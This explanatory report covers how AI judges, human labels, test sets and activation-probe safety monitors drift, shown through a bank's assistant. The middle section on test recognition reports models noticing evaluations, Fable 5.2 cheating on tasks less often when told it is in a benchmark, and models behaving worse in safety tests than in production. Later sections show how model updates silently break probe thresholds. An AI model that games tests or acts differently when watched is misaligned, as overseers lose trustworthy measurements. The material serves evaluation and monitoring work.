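The anchor method treats the human scores as fixed, but people don't always agree with their own earlier scores. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's rating had to move by 4.4 points out of ten before the change was clearly more than noise.

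The same researchers also rated ideas from an AI system. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune how the system selected ideas, and the new selection scored 0.29 points higher. But the unchanged idea's score had risen by 0.44 points, and the improvement disappeared once they subtracted that rise. The 0.44-point rise could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that the researchers' standards changed.

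Errors in the human labels don't make Li's method raise more alarms about an unchanged judge. The software subtracts the same human scores from the judge's old scores and its new ones, so on average the human scores cancel out. The labels are still useful because they show whether a changed judge has moved closer to people or further away. They also reduce the scatter if people and the judge broadly agree on which answers are good.

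A label that becomes outdated is more of a problem. Suppose staff marked an anchor that quotes the bank's old fee as correct, and the bank gives the judge the new price list after the March increase. The judge now marks the old answer as wrong, and if enough anchors mention fees, the verdict is "judge". The judge has indeed changed, but it is right and the label is wrong. If the bank forgets to update the judge, there is no alarm at all, and the judge goes on approving the wrong fee. Li recommends re-labelling the anchors periodically and measuring a new baseline, but leaves open how often. (Choosing which test items to replace is a separate problem.)

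### Anchors that cover too little

Even with correct labels, a small anchor set can give a poor estimate of how much the judge has changed. Zhang and Yang compared 48 anchors with a wider pool of proposals. For Gemma, the new judge appeared stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool. For a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchor estimate was too low, at 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool. The two GPT versions gave different pass/fail results for one in eight anchors, but for one in three proposals in the pool.

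An average can also hide what kind of change took place. These invented scores out of ten show three ways in which a new judge might differ from the old one:

| | Old judge | New judge: stricter | New judge: different order | New judge: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Answer 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Answer 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

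The stricter judge and the one that ranks differently have the same average, but the bank has to handle them differently. It can correct the stricter judge by adding a point to every score. No such adjustment restores the old order, so for the other judge the bank has to either keep the old one or score everything again with the new one. The bank should not use the stuck judge.

Zhang and Yang found real examples that came close to all three. Qwen mostly shifted its scores. Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so much of the change cancelled out in the average. Li's method tracks average gaps, so it could miss a change like Gemma's if the mix of weak and strong answers in the anchors made the changes cancel out. Mistral was the stuck judge, but it still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have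 noticed the fault.

They suggest running about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use. The bank would check whether more than half the scores are identical, then whether the order has changed more than it does when one judge scores the same answers twice, and finally whether over 10 per cent of answers have crossed the pass mark. They set these limits after seeing much of their data, so the exact numbers are provisional. The anchors should resemble the bank's own material, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

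A change confined to one topic is also hard to detect. If the bank's judge marks only mortgage answers 0.10 lower, and a tenth of the anchors are about mortgages, the average gap moves by 0.005. With the same bet of 1, the evidence takes about 740 checks to reach 40, instead of 76. Separate totals for each topic would react faster, but they would need more anchors and a higher threshold, so the bank might use them only for the topics where a wrong score does the most harm.

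The bank could prevent unannounced updates by running an open model as its judge on its own computers. But even a judge that never changes can become less accurate when the answers it scores change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to mathematics problems and asked them to pick the correct answer from a pair. Every judge did worse on pairs from newer, stronger models, which may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Outdated training also mattered, because judges trained on the newer answers did up to 7.6 percentage points better on the same pairs.

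Old anchors can't reveal this fault because the judge still scores them as it did before. The anchor alarm doesn't go off, and if the judge's errors lower the scores of new answers, the verdict is wrongly "system". To find the fault, the bank needs people to score some of the new answers every month.

Those people may also become stricter. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) warns that if all the reviewers' standards drift together, nobody can distinguish that from a change in the system. It recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and treating each version of an AI judge as a separate reviewer. Double scoring can reveal that one reviewer's standards have drifted from the others', but not that everyone's have drifted together. To detect a shared drift, the bank can mix some of January's answers, undated, in with the new ones. If staff now give those old answers lower marks than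 they did in January, their standards have risen or the bank's rules have changed, and the new answers' marks need to be corrected for that difference before anyone blames the assistant.

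## When should a test set with trusted answers be replaced?

The bank's 500 questions can become a worse test even if the judge and the reviewers stay just as strict. Customers ask about different things, correct answers change, questions leak into training data, scores approach 100 per cent, and newer models more easily recognise when they are being tested. Only some of these problems require new questions. An outdated answer only needs correcting, and a test that every model passes can still show whether a later model is worse. New questions also prevent comparison with past scores, unless at least one model answers both sets or the sets share some questions.

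### Customers ask for different things

A test score is an average, so it depends on how many questions each topic has. In this invented example, the assistant is equally good at each topic all year, but the mix of requests changes:

| Topic | Answers that pass | Share of the test | Share of June's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and fees | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Mortgages | 90% | 30% | 20% |
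| Lost cards | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The assistant scores 91 per cent on the test, but only 84 per cent of June's customers get a good answer. The bank can calculate the second figure without writing new questions, by weighting the score on each topic by that topic's share of June's customers. This estimate is imprecise because only 50 of the 500 questions are about lost cards. The assistant's 70 per cent score on those questions has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the topic now makes up 40 per cent of the total weight. Reweighting also can't account for a topic that has no questions in the test.

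### Correct answers change

The bank's March fee increase made some correct answers wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found the same problem in public tests of factual knowledge, most of all in BoolQ, an older set of yes/no questions. The language models' answers mostly agreed better with current facts than with the tests' answers. The problem seemed to affect newer models more, because they more often gave up-to-date answers that the tests marked as wrong.

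An upgrade can therefore lower a model's score. If 20 of the bank's 500 questions depend on the old fee, a model that quotes the new fee scores four percentage points lower than an otherwise identical model that quotes the old one.

The bank should keep the questions and correct the answers. It should also record the period during which each answer was correct, so that it can mark each reply against the fees that applied when it was given.

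### Questions leak into training

A model may have seen the test questions and their answers during training, perhaps because somebody posted them online. If it has memorised them perfectly, the leak raises its score by:

share of questions leaked × (1 − accuracy without the leak)

Leaks distort hard tests much more than easy ones. For the bank, a leak of 10 per cent of the questions adds at most 0.1 × 0.09, or about one point, to the score. On a hard test where the model would otherwise score 50 per cent, a leak of 30 per cent adds 15 points.

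Staff can check for a leak by rewording some questions or changing the numbers in them. A model that passes the originals but fails many of the altered versions has probably memorised the answers. The bank's engineers can cause a similar problem without any leak, by adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passes these particular 500 questions.

### Scores reach the ceiling

A model that scores 99 per cent on a 500-question test set gets only five questions wrong. A new model that makes half as many errors scores half a percentage point higher, which is less than one standard error of the difference. Halving an error rate of 20 per cent would raise the score by ten points, or more than four standard errors. Some of the last five errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which a better model cannot fix.

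But a test at its ceiling is still good for detecting a decline. A fall from 99 to 95 per cent, for example, is more than three standard errors. The bank should add harder questions if it wants to choose between strong models, and keep the easy ones to detect declines.

### Models recognise the test

A fixed test can also become easier to recognise as models improve. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

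These models were answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. Some models do raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

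The 96 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that the model could tell a test from real use, since the model might raise the same suspicion in ordinary work. The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially.

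Evidence on whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

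In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

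*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. These results, which peralice calls very tentative, seem at first to contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding. They may fit it, though, because the added line also hinted at what the test measured.

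The risk that a model will answer differently because it recognises the bank's test depends on the question. Recognising the test won't help a model state a mortgage rate it doesn't know, but it could well make the model more careful than usual about refusing a caller who is impersonating a customer. This uncertainty can be serious enough to stop an evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

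Replacing the questions won't help if the new ones are written in the same style. The bank would do better to take real requests, remove the customers' details, send them through the full assistant, and compare the results with how it handled similar requests from real customers. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's scores with a measure of how recognisable it is as a test. That measure needs care too, because the model that produced a real-use record explained 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the records seemed.

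### Adding 300 human-labelled items a week

Netflix uses a language model to write short explanations of why it recommends a film or series, and uses AI judges to reject bad ones. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company keeps the judges' test set current. The set began with about 900 explanations that people had labelled as passes or failures. During online trials, staff add about 300 newly labelled explanations each week.

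The weekly sample includes explanations that the judges passed at once, passed after a revision, and rejected. It favours new titles, where change is most likely. The sampling rule stays the same so that results can be compared from week to week. At least three people label each explanation, giving 900 or more ratings a week, and the majority label is used.

The company raises an alert if a judge falls too far below the human raters:

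alert if judge's score < raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation

Suppose three raters catch 94, 92 and 90 per cent of the bad explanations one week. Their average is 92 and their standard deviation is 2, so the limit, set two standard deviations below the average, is 88. In a harder week they catch 90, 85 and 80 per cent, which lowers the limit to 75. A judge that catches 80 per cent would raise an alert in the first week but not in the second.

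This avoids blaming the judge for cases that people also find hard. But raters may disagree because their written guidelines have become unclear, and the wider limit could then hide a real decline in the judge's performance. A standard deviation from only three people is also very uncertain.

No judge fell below its limit during a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, so Netflix never had to retune one. The automatic response to an alert has therefore been tested only offline. Kong and colleagues expect viewers and titles to change over years, but their evidence covers only months.

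People who read the samples found problems that the scores didn't reflect. For example, an explanation might compare two stand-up specials that share the same labels but come from very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines. These revisions also change what counts as a pass, so older labels may need rechecking.

Netflix keeps similar numbers of passes and failures in its growing test set so that it has enough failures to test the judges on. Failures are much rarer in practice, so the test set doesn't measure how often Netflix's explanations are bad.

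### Rebuilding test questions without reading real ones

Netflix's staff can read the explanations because a language model wrote them, but a bank or an office software company may not be allowed to read what its customers type. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's ProxyDrift, which builds test requests from summaries instead.

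Microsoft generates new test data every week from descriptions of requests. After each session, a language model inside the protected system describes the request using 21 features, such as its purpose, formality, length and subject. Only this description leaves the system. Software counts how often each feature value occurs and which values tend to occur together, then draws new combinations with similar patterns. Another language model turns each combination into a request.

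To measure how well a test set matches real use, the software calculates for each feature:

match = 1 − (distance from real use ÷ average distance after random shuffling)

The distance measures how much the percentages for each value differ between the test set and real use. Shuffling randomly reassigns the test set's percentages to different values. If the distance is 0.15 and shuffled versions average 0.60, the match is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. A perfect match scores 1, and a test set no better than a random shuffle scores 0. The overall score gives more weight to important features and less to those that overlap with others.

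For requests to create Excel files, Microsoft's old handmade test set scored 0.284 for how well it matched what customers asked for, and the generated set scored 0.917. The generated set scored high partly because the software builds it from the same kind of statistics that it uses to score the match. The old set's score doesn't measure ageing alone, because staff built that set to cover the product's functions and it may never have matched customers' requests.

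The Excel assistant scored much lower on the new test set than on the old one. On a five-point scale, its accuracy fell from 4.29 to 3.71 and its reliability from 3.85 to 3.44. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set inflated the scores. That is plausible, but the generated requests might also be harder than the real ones they imitate. Another language model was right only 54 per cent of the time when telling generated requests from human ones, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that the two are equally difficult.

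ProxyDrift also produces requests without trusted answers. Microsoft has an AI judge mark the results against general criteria. The bank could generate realistic questions about lost cards in the same way, but its staff would still have to write the answers.

### How to link old and new scores

Scores from a fixed test set can be compared over time, but the set may no longer reflect current customers. Replacing it solves that problem, but a lower score could then mean either a worse model or harder questions. If Microsoft had switched test sets without comparing the old and new ones, its records would have shown accuracy falling by 0.58 points on the five-point scale, even for an assistant that hadn't changed.

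Exam boards have a similar problem because they can't set the same paper every year. They use *test equating* to estimate how much harder one paper is than another and put the marks on a common scale.

The simplest way to compare scores across the two sets is to have the same model answer both. If it scores 80 on the old set and 72 on the new one, the new set is 8 points harder for that model. When a later model scores 78 on the new set, the bank can read this as about 86 on the old scale, a gain of 6 points. Comparing the 78 directly with the earlier 80 would wrongly show a loss of 2.

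If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the bank can use questions that appear in both sets:

| | Shared questions | Other questions in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old set | 80 | 80 |
| New model, new set | 84 | 76 |

The new model does 4 points better on the shared questions. If it is also 4 points better on the rest, the old model would have scored 72 on the new questions, so they are again 8 points harder. This estimate is less certain because it relies on two different models. It is better to run the old model on both sets while it is still available.

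Even with one model, the 8-point difference is an estimate. If luck affects each answer independently, two separate sets of 500 questions give a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the real difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13 points. Having four models answer both sets would roughly halve the error.

Using several models also shows whether a single correction works for all of them. If they lose 7, 8, 8 and 9 points on the new set, subtracting 8 is reasonable. If they lose 2, 5, 10 and 15, the new set tests different abilities, and no single number can convert scores from one set to the other. The bank should then start a new series of scores and report it separately from the old one.

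Adding eight points also fails for high scores, because a model that scores 95 per cent on the new set can't score 103 on the old one. The bank can instead compare the odds of passing. Odds of 80 to 20 on the old set are about 1.56 times odds of 72 to 28 on the new one, so the bank multiplies the later model's odds of 95 to 5 by 1.56, which gives about 97 per cent on the old set. This method assumes that the odds differ by the same factor for every model, which the bank can again check by testing several.

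Leaked questions can also invalidate the link. If the new model is no better than the old one and scored 84 on the shared questions only because it had memorised some of them, the new questions are 4 points harder, not 8. Changing the judge between the two tests has a similar effect, which is one reason to keep a separate anchor set for checking judges.

Errors build up if the bank links each new set only to the one before it. With independent errors of 2.7 points per link, the standard error is 5.4 points after four replacements and nearly 20 after a year of weekly replacements. The bank should instead link every new set directly to the same fixed questions.

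### A core, a rotating part and a reserve

The bank can get most of what it needs by dividing its test into three parts. The sizes here are only a starting point:

| Part | Use it to find out | Don't rely on it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen core: 200 questions that stay the same | Whether results have changed since January | How well the assistant handles new kinds of request |
| Rotating part: 200 questions drawn from recent use | How well the assistant handles what customers ask now | Whether it has improved, unless the old and new questions are linked |
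| Private reserve: 100 questions for occasional use | Whether an improvement on the core is real | Small changes, since the standard error is about 3 points |

The bank should create the core and the reserve by splitting one pool of questions at random, so that they are about equally difficult. Suppose the assistant scores 91 on both in January, then 95 on the core and 84 on the reserve a year later. The 11-point gap is nearly three standard errors, so the assistant has probably improved on the core questions without improving at the job. The core questions may have leaked, or engineers may have kept adjusting the assistant until it passed. A gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

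The reserve stays private only if the bank uses it sparingly, perhaps only when approving a new model. Engineers shouldn't see its questions or use its results to adjust the assistant. The provider receives every question the bank sends, so the bank needs an agreement that the provider won't keep the questions or train on them. If a question leaks, the bank could move it to the rotating part.

Staff can replace the rotating questions in batches, or sooner if customers begin asking about something new. They should include some rare but serious requests, such as a report of fraud, even if a sample of recent use contains none. No part of the test will reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought to write a question about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore describes fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and combines them with monitoring and with audits that try to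 provoke bad behaviour.

Even the frozen core will need some repairs. When a fee change invalidates five of its questions, the bank can remove them and recalculate every past score from the remaining 195, provided it has saved the result for each question. If it has saved only the totals, it can no longer compare new scores with January's.

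## What does a model update do to a monitor built for the old model?

When a fee changes, the bank's staff can read the outdated answers and correct them, but they can't do this with a probe, because it consists of thousands of weights fitted to one model's internal activations. After a model update, the probe still produces scores, and the operator keeps using the old threshold. Even if the probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones as well as before, a threshold chosen to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests may now flag 15 per cent of them, or almost none.

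Operators like probes because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway, so they add almost nothing to the cost of an answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe research that informed Google's use of probes against misuse of its Gemini models. A bank that rents a model can't see its activations, so suppose the bank has moved its assistant to an open model on its own computers.

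### What a probe reads

At each layer, a language model represents a request as a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *x*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. Engineers fit the weights to labelled examples so that harmful requests score higher than harmless ones.

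Suppose a layer has three activations, the weights are 2, −1 and 0, and *b* is 0. A request with activations 0.6, 0.3 and 5.0 scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is above a threshold of 0.8. If an update changes the third activation from 5.0 to 9.0, the score stays at 0.9 because that activation has a weight of zero. If the update instead changes the first activation from 0.6 to 0.5, the score falls to 0.7 and the monitor lets the same request through.

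A probe can keep working after a large change inside the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of test prompts. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the available separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the angle alone would predict. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes ignore.

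### Compression does little harm, but fine-tuning often does

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports a larger test on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. It used four kinds of probe, built to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan froze the probes and applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Five compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, and seven fine-tuned it.

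With six layers and five versions of each probe, there were 2,520 test conditions in total. Duan called an AUROC fall of at least 0.05 a big drop and treated a probe as unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
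| LoRA fine-tuning of a compressed model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Engineers can run a LoRA update as an add-on beside the original weights or merge it into them. The results were almost identical either way, so the damage comes from the change to the model, not from how the software applies it.

The 2,520 conditions come from only 21 updated models, because Duan applied several probes at several layers of each one. The contrast between compression and fine-tuning is large and appears in both original models, but the exact percentages would probably change with different fine-tunes.

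The frequency of big drops also depended on what the probe was built to detect: they occurred in 57.1 per cent of conditions for personal information, 35.9 per cent for harmful requests, 21.0 per cent for high-stakes situations and 7.9 per cent for refusals. Duan suggests that detecting personal information may depend on finer details of the activations, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. Two of the seven fine-tunes also directly retrained how the models handle personal information. However, fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes mostly intact, so an operator can't assume that an update damages only the monitor for the behaviour it changes.

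AUROC can also understate the damage at the strict thresholds that operators use. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the share of high-stakes items they caught fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

Duan also trained software to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model. When staff had time to recheck 30 per cent of the probes, choosing them by these predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did. For a model not included in the software's training, the predictions barely beat a table of past averages. An operator could use such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but not as a reason to skip the tests.

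### From 1 per cent to 15 per cent

Duan's main measure was AUROC, which doesn't show how many requests a frozen threshold would flag. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a probe on the older model in each of 16 pairs of public models and set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the newer model. They tested two of the pairs on two datasets each, so there were 18 main cases.

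The share of harmless prompts flagged rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no main case had a larger change in either direction. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes was stale.

If the bank handles 10,000 harmless requests a day, a change of that size raises the number sent to reviewers from about 100 to about 1,500. The table shows seven of the cases.

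| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, compared with before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-trained | 17.4 times as many | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-trained | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of training on instructions | 5.9 times | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
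| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-trained | 1.6 times | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second stage of training on instructions | 1.05 times | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The multiples are averages over 1,000 ways of dividing the harmless prompts into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it. That is why the first is 17.4, although 15.12 is only 15 times 1.01.)

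The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. In those ten cases, the monitor also caught more of the harmful prompts. It had become stricter but no better or worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Eight of the ten came from the nine cases in which the older model was a base model and both versions read plain text. The other nine cases mostly involved models already trained to follow instructions, which read prompts in their usual chat format. Shire and Kim therefore can't say whether the kind of update or the input format explains the difference.

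Similarity between two models' activations is a poor guide to whether a monitor built for one will work on the other. Between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, a standard measure of this similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, where 1 is a perfect match. The monitor still flagged three times as many harmless prompts on Llama-3.1 as on Llama-3.

### Why the alarm rate can rise while AUROC stays still

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the monitor flags everything above a threshold *T*. Then:

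false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − *m*) / *s*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. To flag 1 per cent, the operator has to put *T* about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, because Φ(2.33) = 0.99.

If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations and nobody changes *T*, the threshold is only 2.33 − 1.3 = 1.03 standard deviations above the new harmless mean. Since Φ(1.03) is about 0.85, the monitor flags about 15 per cent of harmless requests.

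AUROC depends on a different quantity. If harmful requests also follow a bell curve, with mean *m*ₕ and the same standard deviation *s*, then:

AUROC = Φ((*m*ₕ − *m*) / (*s*√2))

*T* does not appear in this formula. If the update raises both means by the same amount, their difference doesn't change, and neither does AUROC.

The two formulas also predict how many harmful requests the monitor catches. The Mistral probe's starting AUROC of 0.917 implies that harmful prompts scored about 1.96 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. The table shows the effect of moving all scores together:

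| Shift, in standard deviations | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.917 |
| 0 | 1% | 36% | 0.917 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 55% | 0.917 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 82% | 0.917 |

Shire and Kim measured catch rates of 39.6 per cent before the Mistral update and 79.1 per cent after it. A single shift therefore accounts for most of the change in that case.

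A monitor set to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests has its threshold at the edge of the harmless scores, so a small shift in scores moves many requests across it. The finger scores, by contrast, were far enough from their threshold to fall for 12 years without causing more errors.

With a looser threshold, the false alarm rate grows by a smaller multiple, but the number of extra false alarms doesn't shrink. If the bank had set its threshold to flag 5 per cent of harmless requests, the same shift of 1.3 would raise the rate to about 36 per cent. The rate would be seven times as high instead of 15, but the shift would add more than twice as many false alarms a day as it did at the stricter threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, the number of cases in which the rate at least doubled fell from ten to five when they set the threshold to flag 5 per cent.

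Real updates can also change the spread of the scores. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, a 1 per cent alarm rate becomes 6 per cent. Before they had any scores from their second group of updates, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the changes in mean and spread together would account for the new alarm rate. The change in the rate calculated from both was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90 per cent of 63 cases, compared with 73 per cent when calculated from the shift in the mean alone.

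The agreement was weaker in the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, at 77 per cent with both and 41 per cent with the shift alone. The calculation also uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a past change but can't forecast one.

### When the monitor flags too little

Somebody will notice if a model update causes a flood of burdensome false alarms, but a drop in alerts may look like good news. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmless prompts the monitor flagged fell to about a twentieth of its former level, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also halved, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973.

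The same formulas fit this case fairly well. A downward shift of about 0.9 standard deviations would produce the fall in false alarms and cut the catch rate from roughly 70 to 33 per cent. The update also changed the model's configuration, including how it handles long inputs, so Shire and Kim can't attribute the shift to the new weights alone.

This was the only one of the 18 main cases in which false alarms fell by half or more, and one case is too few to show how common the problem is. The count also depends on which activations the probe uses. The main tests averaged activations over the user's whole message. When Shire and Kim used only the activations at the last position in the prompt, two other updates made the monitor too permissive: Llama-3-Instruct to Llama-3.1-Instruct, and Qwen2-Instruct to Qwen2.5-Instruct. The first of these had made it too strict under the main method.

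A monitor can also catch fewer harmful prompts with almost no change in false alarms. In the main test of the Qwen update, the share of harmless prompts flagged barely changed (1.03 times the old share), but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74.3 to 69.7 per cent. An operator who rechecks only harmless prompts will miss this drop, so the bank should also keep some labelled harmful prompts and check the catch rate for each category.

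### Checking the threshold after an update

The direct way to check the false-alarm rate is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many the monitor flags. This needs no new labels, because a harmless prompt normally stays harmless. It works only if the bank kept the prompts themselves, since the old scores don't measure anything about the new model.

Shire and Kim compared several checks for damaged probes on 156 combinations of update and layer. A probe counted as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting flags on the stored prompts identified 94 per cent of the damaged probes and cleared 89 per cent of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2 per cent of the damaged probes. A general statistical test for any change in the scores identified 97 per cent, but it also raised an alarm about nearly half of the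 undamaged probes.

Small updates also need the check. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model separately on general instructions and on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF), for 25, 100 and 400 steps. After only 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with general instructions. Longer training did not make the error larger. Each result comes from a single training run, but operators still have little reason to exempt a short safety patch from the check.

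The prompts must also resemble the bank's real traffic, because a threshold can be wrong even if the model hasn't changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold set to flag 10 per cent of harmless items flagged 18.7 per cent in a test on the same model. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in one public collection, and it caught only 19 to 34 per cent in another. Running the same stored prompts through the old and new models isolates the effect of the update. Comparing the stored prompts with a fresh sample of the bank's requests shows whether they are still representative.

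### Resetting the threshold

The easiest repair is to choose a new threshold using the same prompts. If the bank has 1,000 harmless prompts, it scores them with the updated model and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags only the ten with the highest scores. In Shire and Kim's nine cases that started from base models, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

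An individual reset is less precise than those averages. When a threshold meant to give a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is set from 1,000 prompts, only ten prompts lie above it. The true rate then has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points and could easily be 0.6 or 1.5 per cent. Using 5,000 prompts cuts the standard error to about 0.14 points.

Resetting the threshold also loses the extra detections that came with the false alarms. The catch rate rose from 39.6 to 79.1 per cent after the Mistral update, then fell to 35.1 per cent after the reset, slightly lower than before the update. The bank should decide deliberately whether to keep some of the gain and pay for more reviewers.

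Resetting the monitor's threshold can't help much if harmful and harmless requests have become harder to tell apart. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with constructed scores. A new threshold recovered 91 per cent of the accuracy lost to a large shift in every score, but only 17 to 37 per cent when the signal had weakened.

Operators can reset the threshold using live traffic instead of stored prompts, for example by keeping the share of all requests flagged the same as before. This works while the share of harmful requests stays constant. But when Shire and Kim raised that share from 1 to 5 per cent, the threshold rose to keep the total number of flags steady, and the monitor caught only about a fifth to a third of the harmful prompts.

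Another shortcut recalculates the average and spread of each activation, which the probe uses to put activations on a common scale. Shire and Kim's probes were trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the middle of the scale was the average of the two groups. Live traffic is mostly harmless, so recalculating from it moves harmless requests towards that middle. False alarms rose to between 5 and 24 times the target. The shortcut worked much better with the original balanced prompts.

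Anyone who can tamper with the update or the stored prompts could also weaken a monitor on purpose, so it matters who is allowed to change the stored references.

### Realigning the activations

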